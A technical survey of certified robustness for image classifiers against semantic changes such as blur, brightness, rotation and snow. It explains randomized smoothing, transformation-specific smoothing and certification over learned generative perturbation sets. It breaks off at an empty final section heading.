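# Certifying robustness to image changes without a formula: smoothing with learned transformation models

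## What a certificate says about a changed image, and why some changes resist it

A robustness certificate is a mathematical guarantee that an image classifier keeps its prediction for a given image under every change of a stated kind, up to a stated size. The change may slightly alter individual pixels, or it may be something a person would recognise and name, such as blur, rotation, a shift in brightness, snow or an edit by a generative model. Changes of the second sort usually leave a picture legible to people but still mislead neural networks. In *TSS*, Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020) tested a network that correctly labelled 74.4% of clean photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes. When an attacker could alter the brightness by up to 40%, the network's accuracy fell to 18.4%.

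For brightness and a few other changes, a certificate follows from a simple rule about what happens when the same change is applied twice. Defocus blur, snow and generative edits have no such rule. For these, one can train a network to imitate the change and certify the classifier with respect to the imitation.

### Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack

Researchers commonly test a classifier's robustness by attacking it. They search the allowed changes to each image for one that flips the prediction, then report the share of images that the classifier still labels correctly. A better search can only lower this share, so the share is an upper limit on the true robustness. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) point out in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that stronger attacks later broke many defences that had looked good on this test.

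A certificate gives a lower bound on robustness. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and for which the proof covers all changes up to a stated size. No attack within that size, including one not yet invented, can push accuracy on the test set below this share. For the remaining images, an attack may exist, or the proof method may be too weak to rule one out.

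*GSmooth* (Hao, Ying and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference with snow. A model may be certified for snow of severity 0.3 and 0.5. At severity 1.0, it may label several snowy pictures correctly but fail on another that the tester did not try.

### Randomized smoothing

Proving anything about the inside of a large network is hard. Cohen and colleagues reported in 2019 that exact verification methods had not scaled beyond networks of about 100,000 activations. Randomized smoothing avoids this problem because it treats the network as a black box.

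The starting point is any trained network, called the base classifier. Given an image x, the method makes many copies, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of each copy, and lets the base classifier label them all. The smoothed classifier returns the label that wins this vote. Write pA for the probability of the winning label and pB for that of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues prove that the smoothed classifier's answer stays the same for every change to the image smaller than the certified radius

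R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

The size of the change is its ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse normal CDF, which turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28. With σ = 0.25, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the radius is 0.125 × 2.56, or about 0.32.

Changing the image by δ shifts the cloud of noisy copies by δ. If δ is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, and the base classifier gives the same label to the same noisy picture whichever cloud it came from. The vote therefore cannot change much. To bound the change, Cohen and colleagues use an argument like the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from statistics about the best test for telling two distributions apart. With two classes, the worst possible base classifier divides the space of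 images with a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. For that classifier, the winning label's share falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ), where Φ is the normal CDF. In the example, a change of size 0.1 lowers the share from 0.9 to 0.81 at worst. A change of size 0.32 can lower it to one half, at which point the label no longer has a majority.

This argument uses only the base classifier's votes, so the method works for networks of any size or design. R is also the largest radius that can be proved from pA and pB alone, because the flat-boundary classifier has exactly these votes and changes its answer just beyond R.

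In practice, nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so the procedure estimates it. Cohen and colleagues first draw 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label. They then draw 100,000 fresh copies, compute a lower confidence bound on pA from the count, and set pB to 1 − pA, which simplifies the radius to σΦ⁻¹(pA). If the bound on pA is not above one half, the procedure abstains. It has at most a 0.1% chance of returning too large a radius, so the certificate for the smoothed classifier holds with high confidence rather than certainty. The number of samples also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies receive the same label, the method cannot certify much beyond 4σ.

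Adding more noise allows a larger certified radius but lowers accuracy. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of test images at radius 0.5, using a smoothed classifier that was right on 67% of unchanged images. With more noise, they certified 12% at radius 3.0, and accuracy on unchanged images fell to 44%.

### Moving the noise from the pixels to the parameter

Radii of this size are too small to cover a change in light or focus. Li, Weber and colleagues (2021), in *Transformation-Specific Smoothing for Robustness Certification*, calculate that brightening an ImageNet picture by 10% moves it an ℓ2 distance of about 38.7. But a single number, the transformation parameter, describes the whole change, so the natural idea is to add the noise to that parameter.

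For brightness, the base classifier labels copies of the picture at random brightness levels. In an example from Li and colleagues, 80% of the copies are labeled "panda", 15% "monkey" and 5% "cat". The same formula for R gives 0.94σ, but R now measures a change in brightness. At σ = 0.4, which they used on ImageNet, the certificate covers any brightness shift up to about 38% of the pixel range.

This carries over only under a condition. The attacker submits an image that has already changed, and the smoothed classifier applies its own random change on top. For the overlap argument to work, the two changes together must amount to one change of the same kind. Write τ(θ, x) for the image x after a transformation with parameter θ. The transformation is resolvable if there is a function γ such that

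τ(θ, τ(ξ, x)) = τ(γ(θ, ξ), x)

for all parameters θ and ξ and all images x. Here ξ is the attacker's choice and θ is the noise. (Li and colleagues also require γ to be smooth and invertible in the noise.) On the original picture the smoothed classifier votes over the images τ(θ, x), and on the attacked picture over the images τ(γ(θ, ξ), x). Both votes concern versions of the same x, and only the distribution of the parameter differs. The comparison of two clouds in a space with 150,000 pixel values has become a comparison of two distributions over one number, or a few.

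Gaussian blur follows the rule. It replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings, with weights that follow a bell curve. If α is the square of the curve's width, then blurring by α and then by β equals blurring once by α + β. For example, a blur of width 3 followed by one of width 4 equals a single blur of width 5, because 9 + 16 = 25. So γ is addition, and the attacker's blur only shifts the noise distribution.

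Blur cannot be negative, so the noise must be one-sided. Li and colleagues get the best results with exponential noise. Shifting an exponential distribution with mean m by α multiplies its density by e^(α/m) wherever the shifted density is nonzero. The probability of a wrong label, at most 1 − pA before the attack, can therefore grow by at most that factor. The prediction is safe as long as (1 − pA)·e^(α/m) stays below one half. To certify α up to 36 (a width of 6 pixels) with m = 10, the base classifier must label more than 98.6% of the randomly blurred copies correctly. With m = 5 it must label more than 99.96% correctly, and no image in the ImageNet experiment passed. Certified accuracy was 51.6% with m = 10 and 48.4% with m = 20, where the noise destroys more detail.

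The function γ need not be addition. Li and colleagues write a joint change of contrast and brightness as e^k(x + b). Applying it with (k₁, b₁) and then with (k₂, b₂) gives the same transformation with parameters k₁ + k₂ and b₁ + e^(−k₁)b₂. The attacker's contrast setting k₁ therefore rescales the brightness noise b₂, in addition to the shift by b₁. A certificate still exists, but it needs an extra step to account for the rescaling.

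### What the composition rule has made possible

Li and colleagues built a framework, TSS, on this rule and tested it on 500 ImageNet pictures. The attacks in the table are adaptive, meaning the attacker searches for the most damaging parameter.

| Change | Certified accuracy | Smoothed classifier under attack | Ordinary network under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur, α up to 36 | 51.6% | 52.6% | 8.2% |
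| Translation, up to 100 pixels | 50.0% | 69.2% | 46.2% |
| Brightness, ±40% | 70.0% | 70.4% | 18.4% |
| Contrast and brightness, ±40% | 61.4% | 68.4% | 0.0% |
| Blur, translation, brightness and contrast together (smaller ranges) | 32.8% | 47.4% | 4.0% |
| Rotation, ±30° | 30.4% | 37.8% | 37.0% |
| Scaling, ±30% | 26.4% | 36.4% | 49.8% |

For blur and brightness, the two limits nearly meet, so the smoothed classifier's true robustness is known to within about a percentage point. For translation, the gap is 19 points. The results for rotation and scaling are much weaker. Under attack, the smoothed classifier barely beats an ordinary network on rotation and does worse on scaling, because the noise greatly reduces its accuracy on unchanged images. It does, however, come with a proof of robustness, which the ordinary network lacks.

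In *General Lipschitz*, Korzh, Pautov and colleagues (2023) keep the composition rule but replace the hand derivation for each transformation with a numerical one. They treat the smoothed classifier's score for the correct class as a function of the transformation parameter and bound its slope. Adding up the slope bound along a path from "no change" to the target parameter limits how far the score can fall. If this guarantees that the score stays above one half, the certificate covers every parameter on the path. For additive Gaussian noise, the procedure reproduces the formula of Cohen and colleagues. It is more useful for combinations of transformations that are unwieldy to derive by hand. On ImageNet, they certify 62% for gamma correction (a nonlinear brightness adjustment) combined with contrast. Results are poor for other combinations, such as 9% for contrast with translations of up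 to 25 pixels. They attribute this to noise so heavy that the correct class often gets less than half the vote.

Korzh and colleagues' comparison with TSS needs care. For translations of up to 56 pixels in each direction, they report 49% for their own method and 28% for TSS, but Li and colleagues had reported 50.0% for TSS over a wider range. At least part of the difference must come from settings such as the noise level and the number of samples. The slope bounds are also estimates, with a numerical error that Korzh and colleagues find small but that still affects the guarantee. They state that the method covers only resolvable transformations.

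### Changes with no usable rule

The table includes rotation, although rotation is not resolvable. A rotated image rarely fits the pixel grid, so the software interpolates between neighbouring pixels. As a result, turning a picture by 15° twice gives a slightly different image from turning it by 30° once. Li and colleagues instead choose a grid of angles, use pixel noise again to certify a pixel radius at each one, and show that every rotated image in between lies within that radius of a grid image. The last step requires a Lipschitz constant, an upper bound on how far the output can move per unit of movement of the input, which they derive specifically for rotation with bilinear interpolation. On CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 pixel images in ten classes, they used 556 angles.

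Other changes break the composition rule more thoroughly than rotation does. An out-of-focus lens spreads each point of light over a disc, and spreading it twice gives a soft-edged spot that no single disc reproduces. Zoom blur averages copies of the picture at several magnifications, and a second pass mixes in copies at products of those magnifications, with different weights. Pixelation replaces blocks of pixels by their average. In a row of pixels that starts a, b, c, d, blocks of three give (a + b + c)/3 for the first block. Blocks of two followed by blocks of three give (a + b)/3 + (c + d)/6, which no single block size yields. Snow depends on where the flakes fall as well as on how heavy it is, and two snowfalls leave two layers of flakes. A generative model can edit a picture it has already edited, but nothing ensures that a single edit would have produced the same picture.

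Hao and colleagues describe zoom blur, defocus blur and pixelation as lacking closed-form expressions. This is a little misleading, since short programs compute all three, and benchmark designers use such programs to generate test images. A generative edit is also a computation, a single pass through a known network or several. Rotation, for its part, has an exact formula and is still not resolvable. What these changes lack is a composition rule or, failing that, a usable bound on how far the image moves as the parameter moves. (For real snow or a real change of weather there may be no program either, only photographs.)

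In principle, the method for rotation could fill much of the gap, since Li and colleagues say that it applies to any change whose pixel values vary continuously with the parameter. But somebody has to derive a bound separately for each change, and the bound has to be tight enough to fit inside the modest pixel radius that smoothing provides. Hao and colleagues object to this labour. The number of grid points also grows exponentially with the number of parameters. A grid over one angle is manageable, but a grid over the position of every snowflake, or over a latent code (the vector from which a generative model produces its output) with dozens of entries, is not. Pixelation may be an exception, because a 32-pixel image allows only a few dozen block sizes and a tester could run them all.

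Without a certificate, we can only measure accuracy. Li and colleagues tested their smoothed classifiers at the highest severity of CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, two benchmarks with around 20 corruptions such as fog, snow and frost. On CIFAR-10-C, the smoothed classifier reached 67.4%, against 53.9% for an ordinary network and 65.6% for AugMix, a training method that mixes randomly altered copies of each image. On ImageNet-C, the smoothed classifier reached 21.9% and AugMix 25.7%. Training against blur, brightness, contrast and translation evidently helps against other corruptions too, but these figures don't guarantee robustness to any of them. In a 2022 comparison of certified accuracies by Hao and colleagues, none of the earlier methods had a result for defocus blur, zoom blur, rotational blur or pixelation.

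Methods that certify against such changes with a learned model first train a network to reproduce the change. Some train it on pairs of original and changed images, so that it learns the set of possible changes. Others, such as that of Hao and colleagues, fit a surrogate to a program that computes the change. Researchers then add random noise to the network's parameters or latent code, have the base classifier vote on the resulting images, and derive a certified radius from the vote. The radius applies to images that the trained network can produce. Whether it also applies to pictures from a badly focused camera, or of a street in real snow, depends on how closely the network matches the real change, which the vote does not measure.

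## Learning the set of possible changes from pairs of images

A tester who has both an original image and a changed version of it can check directly how well a learned model reproduces the change. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*, build their method on such pairs. A pair might be a photograph and the same photograph with computed fog, or one room under two different lamps. From many pairs they train a generator, a network g that takes an image x and a latent code z and returns a changed version of x. The learned perturbation set of x is everything the generator can produce while the latent code stays within a ball of radius ε:

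S(x) = {g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε}.

If g added z to the pixels, S(x) would be the ball of small pixel changes that Cohen and colleagues certify. With a trained generator, changing z within the ball instead varies the amount of fog or blur in the image. Attackers and defenders can both work with this exact set, but its definition doesn't guarantee that it includes real fog.

### Encoder, prior and decoder

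The generator g is the trained decoder of a conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE), a generative model with three networks. The encoder takes the original image x and the changed image x̃, and returns a mean and a standard deviation for each entry of the latent code. These define a Gaussian distribution over codes for this particular change. The prior network takes only x and returns a distribution over codes that are plausible for this image when the change is unknown. The decoder takes x and a code z and returns an image.

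For each pair, the training procedure draws a code from the encoder's cloud, decodes it, and adjusts all three networks to increase

E[log p(x̃ | z, x)] − KL(q(z | x, x̃) ‖ p(z | x)).

Here q is the encoder's distribution, p(z | x) is the prior network's, and E averages over codes drawn from q. The reconstruction term, on the left, equals minus half the squared pixel distance between the decoded image and x̃, plus a constant. The KL divergence, on the right, measures how much q differs from p(z | x) and is zero when they are identical.

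With the reconstruction term alone, the encoder could place the codes for fog and snow so far out in the latent space that a ball of moderate size would contain neither. The KL term pulls the codes of real changes towards a region that the prior network can predict from x alone. This is essential for a new image, which has no x̃ to give the encoder.

The prior network also determines the centre and shape of the ball. If its means and standard deviations for an image x are μ(x) and σ(x), a point u with ‖u‖ ≤ ε gives the code z = μ(x) + σ(x)·u, entry by entry. The radius ε is therefore measured in standard deviations, and the region of allowed codes shifts and stretches from image to image. Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022) later adopted this construction in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* and pointed out that the same radius therefore means different things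 for different images and generators.

To choose ε, Wong and Kolter measure, for each held-out pair, how far the centre of the encoder's cloud lies from the centre of the prior network's cloud, in these standard deviations. They set ε to the largest distance, so a single unusual pair can determine the size of every set. They accept this because a set that is too small would understate what an attacker can do.

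### Two criteria for a learned set

Wong and Kolter define two properties that relate a learned set to real changed images.

The first is the necessary subset property. S(x) has this property at error δ for a pair (x, x̃) if it contains an image x′ with d(x′, x̃) < δ, where d is a distance such as the mean squared difference between pixels. Testing this means searching the ball for the code whose image is closest to x̃. The distance between that image and x̃ is the approximation error, which is zero for a set given by an exact formula.

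The other property, sufficient likelihood, concerns random draws. Draw codes from a Gaussian cut off at radius ε, and treat each decoded image g(z, x) as the centre of a Gaussian in pixel space with density p_θ, where θ = g(z, x). The set has sufficient likelihood at level δ if the density it gives to the real changed image, averaged over the codes, is at least δ:

E[p_θ(x̃)] ≥ δ.

In their experiments, Wong and Kolter track this property using the expected approximation error, which is the average squared distance between x̃ and a random member of the set.

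The necessary subset property alone would be too easy to satisfy, because the set of all possible images contains every changed image. But a random draw from that set would almost never resemble a foggy version of x, so the likelihood would be tiny.

### What training guarantees

Theorem 1 in Wong and Kolter's paper connects the CVAE's training objective to the necessary subset property. Take a pair for which training has brought the reconstruction term to at least R and the KL term to at most ½ΣKᵢ, where Kᵢ limits the contribution of latent coordinate i. Let m be the number of pixel values in the image. Choose any α between 0 and 1, and let r be the radius of the ball that holds a fraction 1 − α of a standard Gaussian in the latent space. Then there is a code z with

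‖(z − μ(x))/σ(x)‖ ≤ Br + √(ΣKᵢ)

and

‖g(z, x) − x̃‖² ≤ −(2R + m log 2π)/(1 − α).

The first inequality means that the code lies in a ball of known radius, and the second bounds the error of the image produced from that code. B is a constant that depends on the Kᵢ and falls to 1 as they go to zero.

The proof first bounds the squared error averaged over the encoder's cloud. Because the reconstruction term is at least R, this average is at most D = −(2R + m log 2π). The central part of the cloud holds 1 − α of its mass. If every code there had a squared error above D/(1 − α), the average over the whole cloud would exceed D, so at least one central code has a squared error of D/(1 − α) or less. With α = ½, for instance, some code in the inner half of the cloud has at most twice the average squared error.

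The remaining step is to show that this code is also close to the centre of the prior network's cloud, because S(x) is built around that point. The KL term limits the distance between the two clouds' centres, which gives √(ΣKᵢ), and how much wider the encoder's cloud can be than the prior network's, which gives the factor B.

If training were perfect, R would reach its maximum and the Kᵢ would reach zero, so the radius would shrink to r and the error to zero. Wong and Kolter caution in a footnote that these limits may be unattainable, because variational autoencoders generally leave a gap between the encoder's distribution and the one it approximates. A more basic obstacle is that if the KL term were exactly zero, the encoder's distribution would be the same whether x̃ showed fog or snow, and the decoder would have no information about which to draw. Both limits can therefore hold together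 only if each image has a single possible changed version.

The theorem also assumes that R and the Kᵢ hold for the pair being considered. Training can ensure this for the pairs it uses, but for a new image it has to be checked by measurement. Even where the assumption holds, the bound is loose. For CIFAR-10, Wong and Kolter used a latent code with about 500 entries, and half the mass of a Gaussian in 500 dimensions lies within a radius of about 22. The average KL term on test images was 69.3, which adds √(2 × 69.3), or about 12. For a typical pair, the theorem therefore guarantees a close match only within a radius of 34 at best, while the set they used has a radius of 28. A much smaller r would close the gap, but it would make 1 − α so small that the error bound became useless. The support for the set they used therefore comes from measured errors.

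Theorem 2, on sufficient likelihood, bounds the expected approximation error by the error bound of Theorem 1 times a constant H, which grows exponentially with r and the Kᵢ. Wong and Kolter consider some gap between the two bounds desirable, because a set whose average member had to be close to one particular x̃ would have little variety.

Neither theorem limits how far a member of S(x) can be from a real change. Wong and Kolter illustrate this with an error function that is zero everywhere except for a spike of height a and width 2/a². As a grows, the average error goes to zero while the maximum goes to infinity. A trained CVAE could similarly have a low average error but still have a few codes that produce nonsense. A classifier that fails only on those codes would lose its certificate even though its failures don't correspond to real changes.

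### Three tests

Wong and Kolter tested the construction on three collections of pairs.

They began with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and changed the digits by rotation, translation and skew. The experimental details describe rotations of up to 45°, scaling by a factor of 0.7 to 1.3 and random placement in a larger frame. A program can produce these changes exactly, so the only reason to learn them was to see how close a learned set comes to the true one.

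The CIFAR-10 experiment uses 12 corruptions at the highest of five severities: defocus, glass, motion and zoom blur, snow, frost, fog, brightness, contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression. Applying each one to the 50,000 training images gives 600,000 changed images. The corruptions include defocus blur, zoom blur, pixelation and snow, for which the composition rule gives no certificate. However, programs generate all 12, including the snow, frost and fog.

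The third collection contains 1,000 real scenes, each photographed under 25 different lightings. This is the only one of the three in which a camera recorded the change.

| Setting | Radius ε | Approximation error | Expected approximation error | Largest error found in the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: rotation, translation, skew | 14 | 0.11 | 0.54 | 1.03 |
| CIFAR-10: 12 corruptions | 28 | 0.005 | 0.029 | 0.17 |
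| Scenes under 25 lightings | 17 | 0.006 | 0.049 | 0.13 |

All errors are averages over test images that the CVAE had not trained on. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a mean squared error of 0.005 corresponds to a typical error of about 7% of the range at each pixel. The generated pictures still look right with an error of this size, but it isn't negligible for a classifier that small pixel changes can fool. Some corrupted images may also lie much farther from the set than the average. The last digit of the reported errors may not be reliable. For CIFAR-10, the detailed results give an error of 0.005 for the code that the encoder proposes and 0.006 after a further search, although that search starts from the encoder's code and should only reduce the error.

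The expected errors are five to eight times as large as the approximation errors. Much of this difference is unavoidable. If x̃ is a foggy picture, a random member of the set may well show blur or pixelation instead, and its distance from x̃ will be large even if it's a good blurred picture. The expected error therefore reflects the variety of the set as well as its faithfulness.

On MNIST, very little data was enough. With a single changed copy of each digit, the approximation error was 0.10, about the same as with an unlimited supply of fresh copies. The method did much worse on changes without structure. When Wong and Kolter trained it on random pixel noise of up to 0.3 per pixel, the approximation error was 0.25 to 0.27, hardly better than the 0.32 of a random draw. They had to reduce the weight of the KL term to one hundredth to get reasonable samples at all. A CVAE works by summarising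 a change in a compact code, and independent noise at every pixel has no compact summary. (A formula describes that set exactly, so nobody needs to learn it.)

The lighting set also remained accurate at higher resolution. Increasing the image size from 125 × 187 to 500 × 750 pixels without enlarging the latent code raised the approximation error from 0.006 to 0.009.

Another way to test the learned set is to train a classifier on images drawn from it. An ordinary network labelled 67.0% of the corrupted CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Training on the corrupted images themselves raised this to 87.7%, and training on random draws from the learned sets raised it to 90.5%. On three corruptions that neither the CVAE nor the classifier had trained on, accuracy was 85.0% with the corrupted images and 89.6% with the learned sets, so the generator seems to have captured something more general than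 the 12 corruptions. In the lighting experiment, where the task was to label the material at each pixel, training on real photographs worked better, with 45.2% accuracy against 41.5% for images from the learned set.

### How to form the pairs

For CIFAR-10, the clean original of every corrupted picture is available, so the natural choice is to pair the two. The lighting collection has no originals, only 25 equally valid versions of each scene, so Wong and Kolter paired versions at random. To test whether random pairing makes the model worse, they trained CVAEs on CIFAR-10 with three ways of pairing. The approximation error in the table is what remains after the search.

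| Image given to the generator → image to reproduce | Radius ε | Approximation error | Expected approximation error | KL term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original → corrupted | 28 | 0.006 | 0.029 | 69.3 |
| Original or corrupted → original or corrupted | 34 | 0.010 | 0.035 | 160.6 |
| Corrupted → another corrupted | 28 | 0.007 | 0.038 | 182.9 |

Starting from the original gives the lowest errors and a far smaller KL term, and Wong and Kolter recommend it whenever an original exists. This is because a generator that starts from a clean picture only has to add the corruption, such as fog, while one that starts from a blurred picture must first recover details that the blur has destroyed, which the latent code has to encode. Mixing originals and corrupted pictures also enlarges the ball, probably because the generator must be able to produce clean pictures as well.

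### Corruptions sort by distance in the latent space

Wong and Kolter measured how far from the centre of the ball the encoder places each corrupted test image. A quarter of the images lie within 2.7, half within 3.9 and three quarters within 10.2. The farthest is at 26.6, just inside the radius of 28.

The distance depends strongly on the kind of corruption. A ball of radius 5 contains all the defocus blur, motion blur and JPEG compression, but it leaves out frost, fog, snow, elastic distortion and glass blur. Every corrupted image in the experiment has the highest severity, so differences in severity level don't explain this variation.

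The training objective probably explains this. A code at distance t from the centre adds t²/2 to the KL term, so a distance of 3 adds 4.5 and a distance of 10 adds 50. Placing a change far out therefore lowers the loss only when it greatly improves the reconstruction. Fog and frost alter large parts of a picture, and the pattern of frost also varies, so their codes must contain more information than the code for a fixed blur.

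Increasing the latent radius from 5 to 10 in this learned set mainly adds new kinds of corruption, whereas a larger radius in the brightness certificates of Li and colleagues means a larger shift in brightness. A guarantee up to radius 5 covers strong defocus blur, as far as the generator reproduces it, but does not cover snow at the tested severity. This matters in practice because the radii that Wong and Kolter could certify by adding noise to the latent code are near the small end of the scale.

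The order of the corruptions results from training, so a CVAE trained on different data or with a different weight on the KL term could sort them differently. A radius is therefore informative only together with a plot of the corruptions inside it.

### Later use of the construction

Wu and colleagues trained CVAE sets for scale, brightness, contrast and Gaussian blur on MNIST, and for brightness and fog on CIFAR-10. They joined the generator to the classifier and applied tools that verify networks exactly, without random noise. They acknowledge that the quality of the guarantee depends on that of the generator. When a proof fails, however, the tool returns an image that a person can inspect to decide whether the classifier or the generator is at fault.

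A similar set has become a standard test for verification tools. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) describes a benchmark in which a generator trained on shear, a slanting distortion, feeds an MNIST classifier. The benchmark appears again in the results of *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025). It applies a simple geometric change to small images, a simpler case than adding snow to a street scene.

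Wong and Kolter suggest that later work try other generative models, and the definition of S(x) allows this. A diffusion or flow model turns random noise into an image through a series of steps or a continuous transformation. It could replace the decoder if it also received x as input and its random input stayed within a ball. One could measure the approximation error in the same way. Theorem 1 would not apply, since its proof relies on the Gaussian encoder and prior of a CVAE. The latent code would also usually have as many entries as the image has pixel values, so the ball would be harder to search than the CVAE's.

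### Learning without pairs

For real weather, pairs are hard to obtain because a photographer would have to return to the same street in the snow, with the same camera position and the same parked cars. *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, Hassani and Pappas, 2020) avoids this problem by using two unpaired collections, such as street signs in clear weather and street signs in snow, where no sign has to appear in both.

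Robey and colleagues use these to train what they call a model of natural variation, G(x, δ). Here δ is a short vector that controls the conditions, and no longer stands for an error. For a random image from A and a random δ, the output should have the same distribution as the images in B. Training minimises a distance between the two distributions. Most of the experiments use MUNIT, an existing method for translating images from one collection to another. It splits an image into content, such as the sign, and conditions, such as the weather, and can redraw the same content under new conditions. Each entry of δ ranges from −1 to 1. Two entries were enough for small images, but larger images needed eight.

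Robey and colleagues use the model to train classifiers, not to certify them. In one experiment, they learned a model of snow from pictures of street signs in clear weather and moderate snow, then tested their classifier on the heaviest snow in the collection. It reached 70.7%, against 60.9% for an ordinary classifier, even though the ordinary one was trained on labelled pictures of moderate snow. On ImageNet pictures with artificial snow, accuracy rose from 20.9% to 31.1%. With artificial fog, their classifier reached 24.6%, less than the 29.1% of AugMix, which uses no learned model.

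When a program for a change already exists, learning the change from data may bring no gain. In *Towards Robustness to Natural Variations and Distribution Shift (Student Abstract)*, Martínez-Martínez, Brown and Caceres (2024) compared training methods on photographs of house numbers with greatly increased brightness. Training with a learned model of Robey and colleagues gave 78.4% to 80.3% accuracy, depending on the choice of δ. AugMix, which included the actual brightness function, gave 82.6%, and training without any variation gave 44.3%. The study was small and used a simple network, but the result is unsurprising.

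A generator can match the overall distribution of images while changing individual images incorrectly. For example, it could turn every clear stop sign into a snowy speed-limit sign, and vice versa, and still produce the right mixture of snowy signs. MUNIT separates content from conditions, which discourages such swaps but doesn't rule them out. Robey and colleagues state that learned models are not guaranteed to always reflect natural conditions accurately. In their experiments, a model for contrast produced random noise after 10 training steps, and a classifier trained with it did no better than an ordinary one. Accuracy rose as they used versions of the model from later in its training, up to 4,000 steps. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) still relies mainly on MUNIT to learn such models.

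Wong and Kolter argue that pairs allow them to learn more targeted and complex sets, while Robey and colleagues stress that their method handles more challenging natural changes because it doesn't need pairs. Pairs also help with certification, because they supply the real x̃ needed to measure a set's approximation error. With two unpaired collections there is no x̃ for any given x, so one can't test the necessary subset property and can only judge whether the generated images look right. Keeping a modest number of pairs for testing would fix this, even for a generator trained without them. But such pairs are hard to photograph for real snowfall, and Wong and Kolter's own experiments used computer-generated snow.

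## Adding noise to the latent code of a conditional generator

A learned perturbation set is a ball of latent codes that a generator turns into images. Randomized smoothing already gives certificates for balls, so Wong and Kolter could apply it with almost no changes. They add Gaussian noise to the latent code instead of the pixels, so the certified radius is a distance in latent space.

### From random codes to a radius

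Let h be the base classifier and x the picture to certify. Locus Lab (2020), the research group behind the method, uses g in its blog post's program for the whole generator, including the prior network's shift and scaling. The latent code z = 0 is therefore the centre of the learned set for every picture.

Certification follows the procedure of Cohen and colleagues, except that the noise passes through the generator before it reaches the classifier. The generator turns each random code z, whose entries have mean zero and standard deviation σ, into an image g(z, x), which h labels. The most common label among 100 codes becomes the candidate, and 10,000 fresh codes give a lower bound pA on its probability. This bound has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high. If pA is above one half, the procedure returns the candidate with the radius σΦ⁻¹(pA).

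Wong and Kolter also train h on images generated with the same amount of noise, since an ordinary network would do badly in the vote. In Locus Lab's demonstration, an ordinary network labels versions of one frog picture. With σ = 0.01 and 500 samples, the bound on pA is 0.522 and the certified radius is about 0.0005, while the learned set for that frog has a radius of 10.6.

### Why any generator will do

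The proof by Cohen and colleagues covers any function, deterministic or random, that takes a vector and returns a class. With x held fixed, h(g(z, x)) is such a function of z, so the overlap argument applies to two clouds of codes, one centred at 0 and the other at the attacker's code. It requires only that g and h process a code the same way whichever cloud it came from. The bound therefore holds even if the generator's output changes abruptly between neighbouring codes, or if the generator draws its own random numbers while producing an image.

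The method needs no Lipschitz constant for the generator because the noise itself limits how fast the vote can change. In a footnote, Cohen and colleagues mention a later result that if p is the smoothed classifier's score for a class, Φ⁻¹(p) changes by at most 1/σ per unit the input moves. Here the input is the latent code, so the limit is the same however erratic the generator is. An erratic generator may still lower pA, and therefore the radius, because the classifier could label its images less consistently.

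We would need a Lipschitz constant to convert the radius into a distance between images. Without one, the certificate covers a set of codes, and we have to look at the decoded images to see what kind of change it covers.

### Certified accuracy on corrupted pictures

Wong and Kolter tested the method on the CIFAR-10 generator they had trained on 12 corruptions. They report certified accuracy at radii of 2.7, 3.9 and 10.2, within which the encoder places a quarter, half and three quarters of the corrupted pictures, respectively.

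| Noise σ | Largest possible radius | Accuracy on clean pictures | Accuracy on the 12 corruptions | Accuracy on 3 unseen corruptions | Certified at 2.7 | Certified at 3.9 | Certified at 10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 2.7 | 93.8% | 92.5% | 84.2% | 34.7% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.22 | 3.9 | 94.0% | 92.6% | 83.9% | 66.1% | 15.3% | 0% |
| 3.19 | 10.2 | 86.7% | 84.7% | 65.0% | 86.7% | 39.4% | 0% |

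The second column follows from the number of samples. If the true probability of a label were p, all 10,000 images would receive it with probability p^10,000. The procedure can only rule out values of p for which this is below 0.001, so the best possible lower bound on p is 0.001^(1/10,000), or 0.9993. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9993) is about 3.2, no picture can get a radius above 3.2σ. Wong and Kolter chose the three noise levels so that this maximum matches the three radii.

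Three of the four zeros in the table therefore occur because the radius is above the ceiling for that noise level. With σ = 0.84, for example, the procedure could not certify a radius of 3.9 even for a perfect classifier. The remaining zero, at σ = 3.19 and radius 10.2, occurs because no test picture received all 10,000 votes, which reaching the ceiling requires. A single dissenting vote lowers the radius from 10.2 to about 9.9. At the two lower noise levels, 34.7% and 15.3% of the pictures reached their ceilings.

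Taking more samples would raise the ceiling only slowly. With 100,000 samples, it would rise to 3.8σ for ten times the computation. Certifying a radius of 10.2 with σ = 3.19 would then no longer require a unanimous vote, but only about 40 of the 100,000 votes could dissent.

The 86.7% certified accuracy that Wong and Kolter report at radius 2.7 with σ = 3.19 looks doubtful because it equals the accuracy on clean pictures. For both figures to be right, every correctly labelled picture must have a pA of at least 80%, yet fewer than half of those pictures reach the 89% needed for radius 3.9. This is possible, but a copying error seems at least as likely. The true value can't be below the 39.4% certified at radius 3.9. Locus Lab reports that a network trained on adversarial images from the same generator kept 72.1% accuracy under attack at radius 2.7, 66.1% at 3.9 and 55.6% at 10.2. These are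 upper limits on the robustness of a different classifier, but they make 86.7% look high.

### How far the noise reaches

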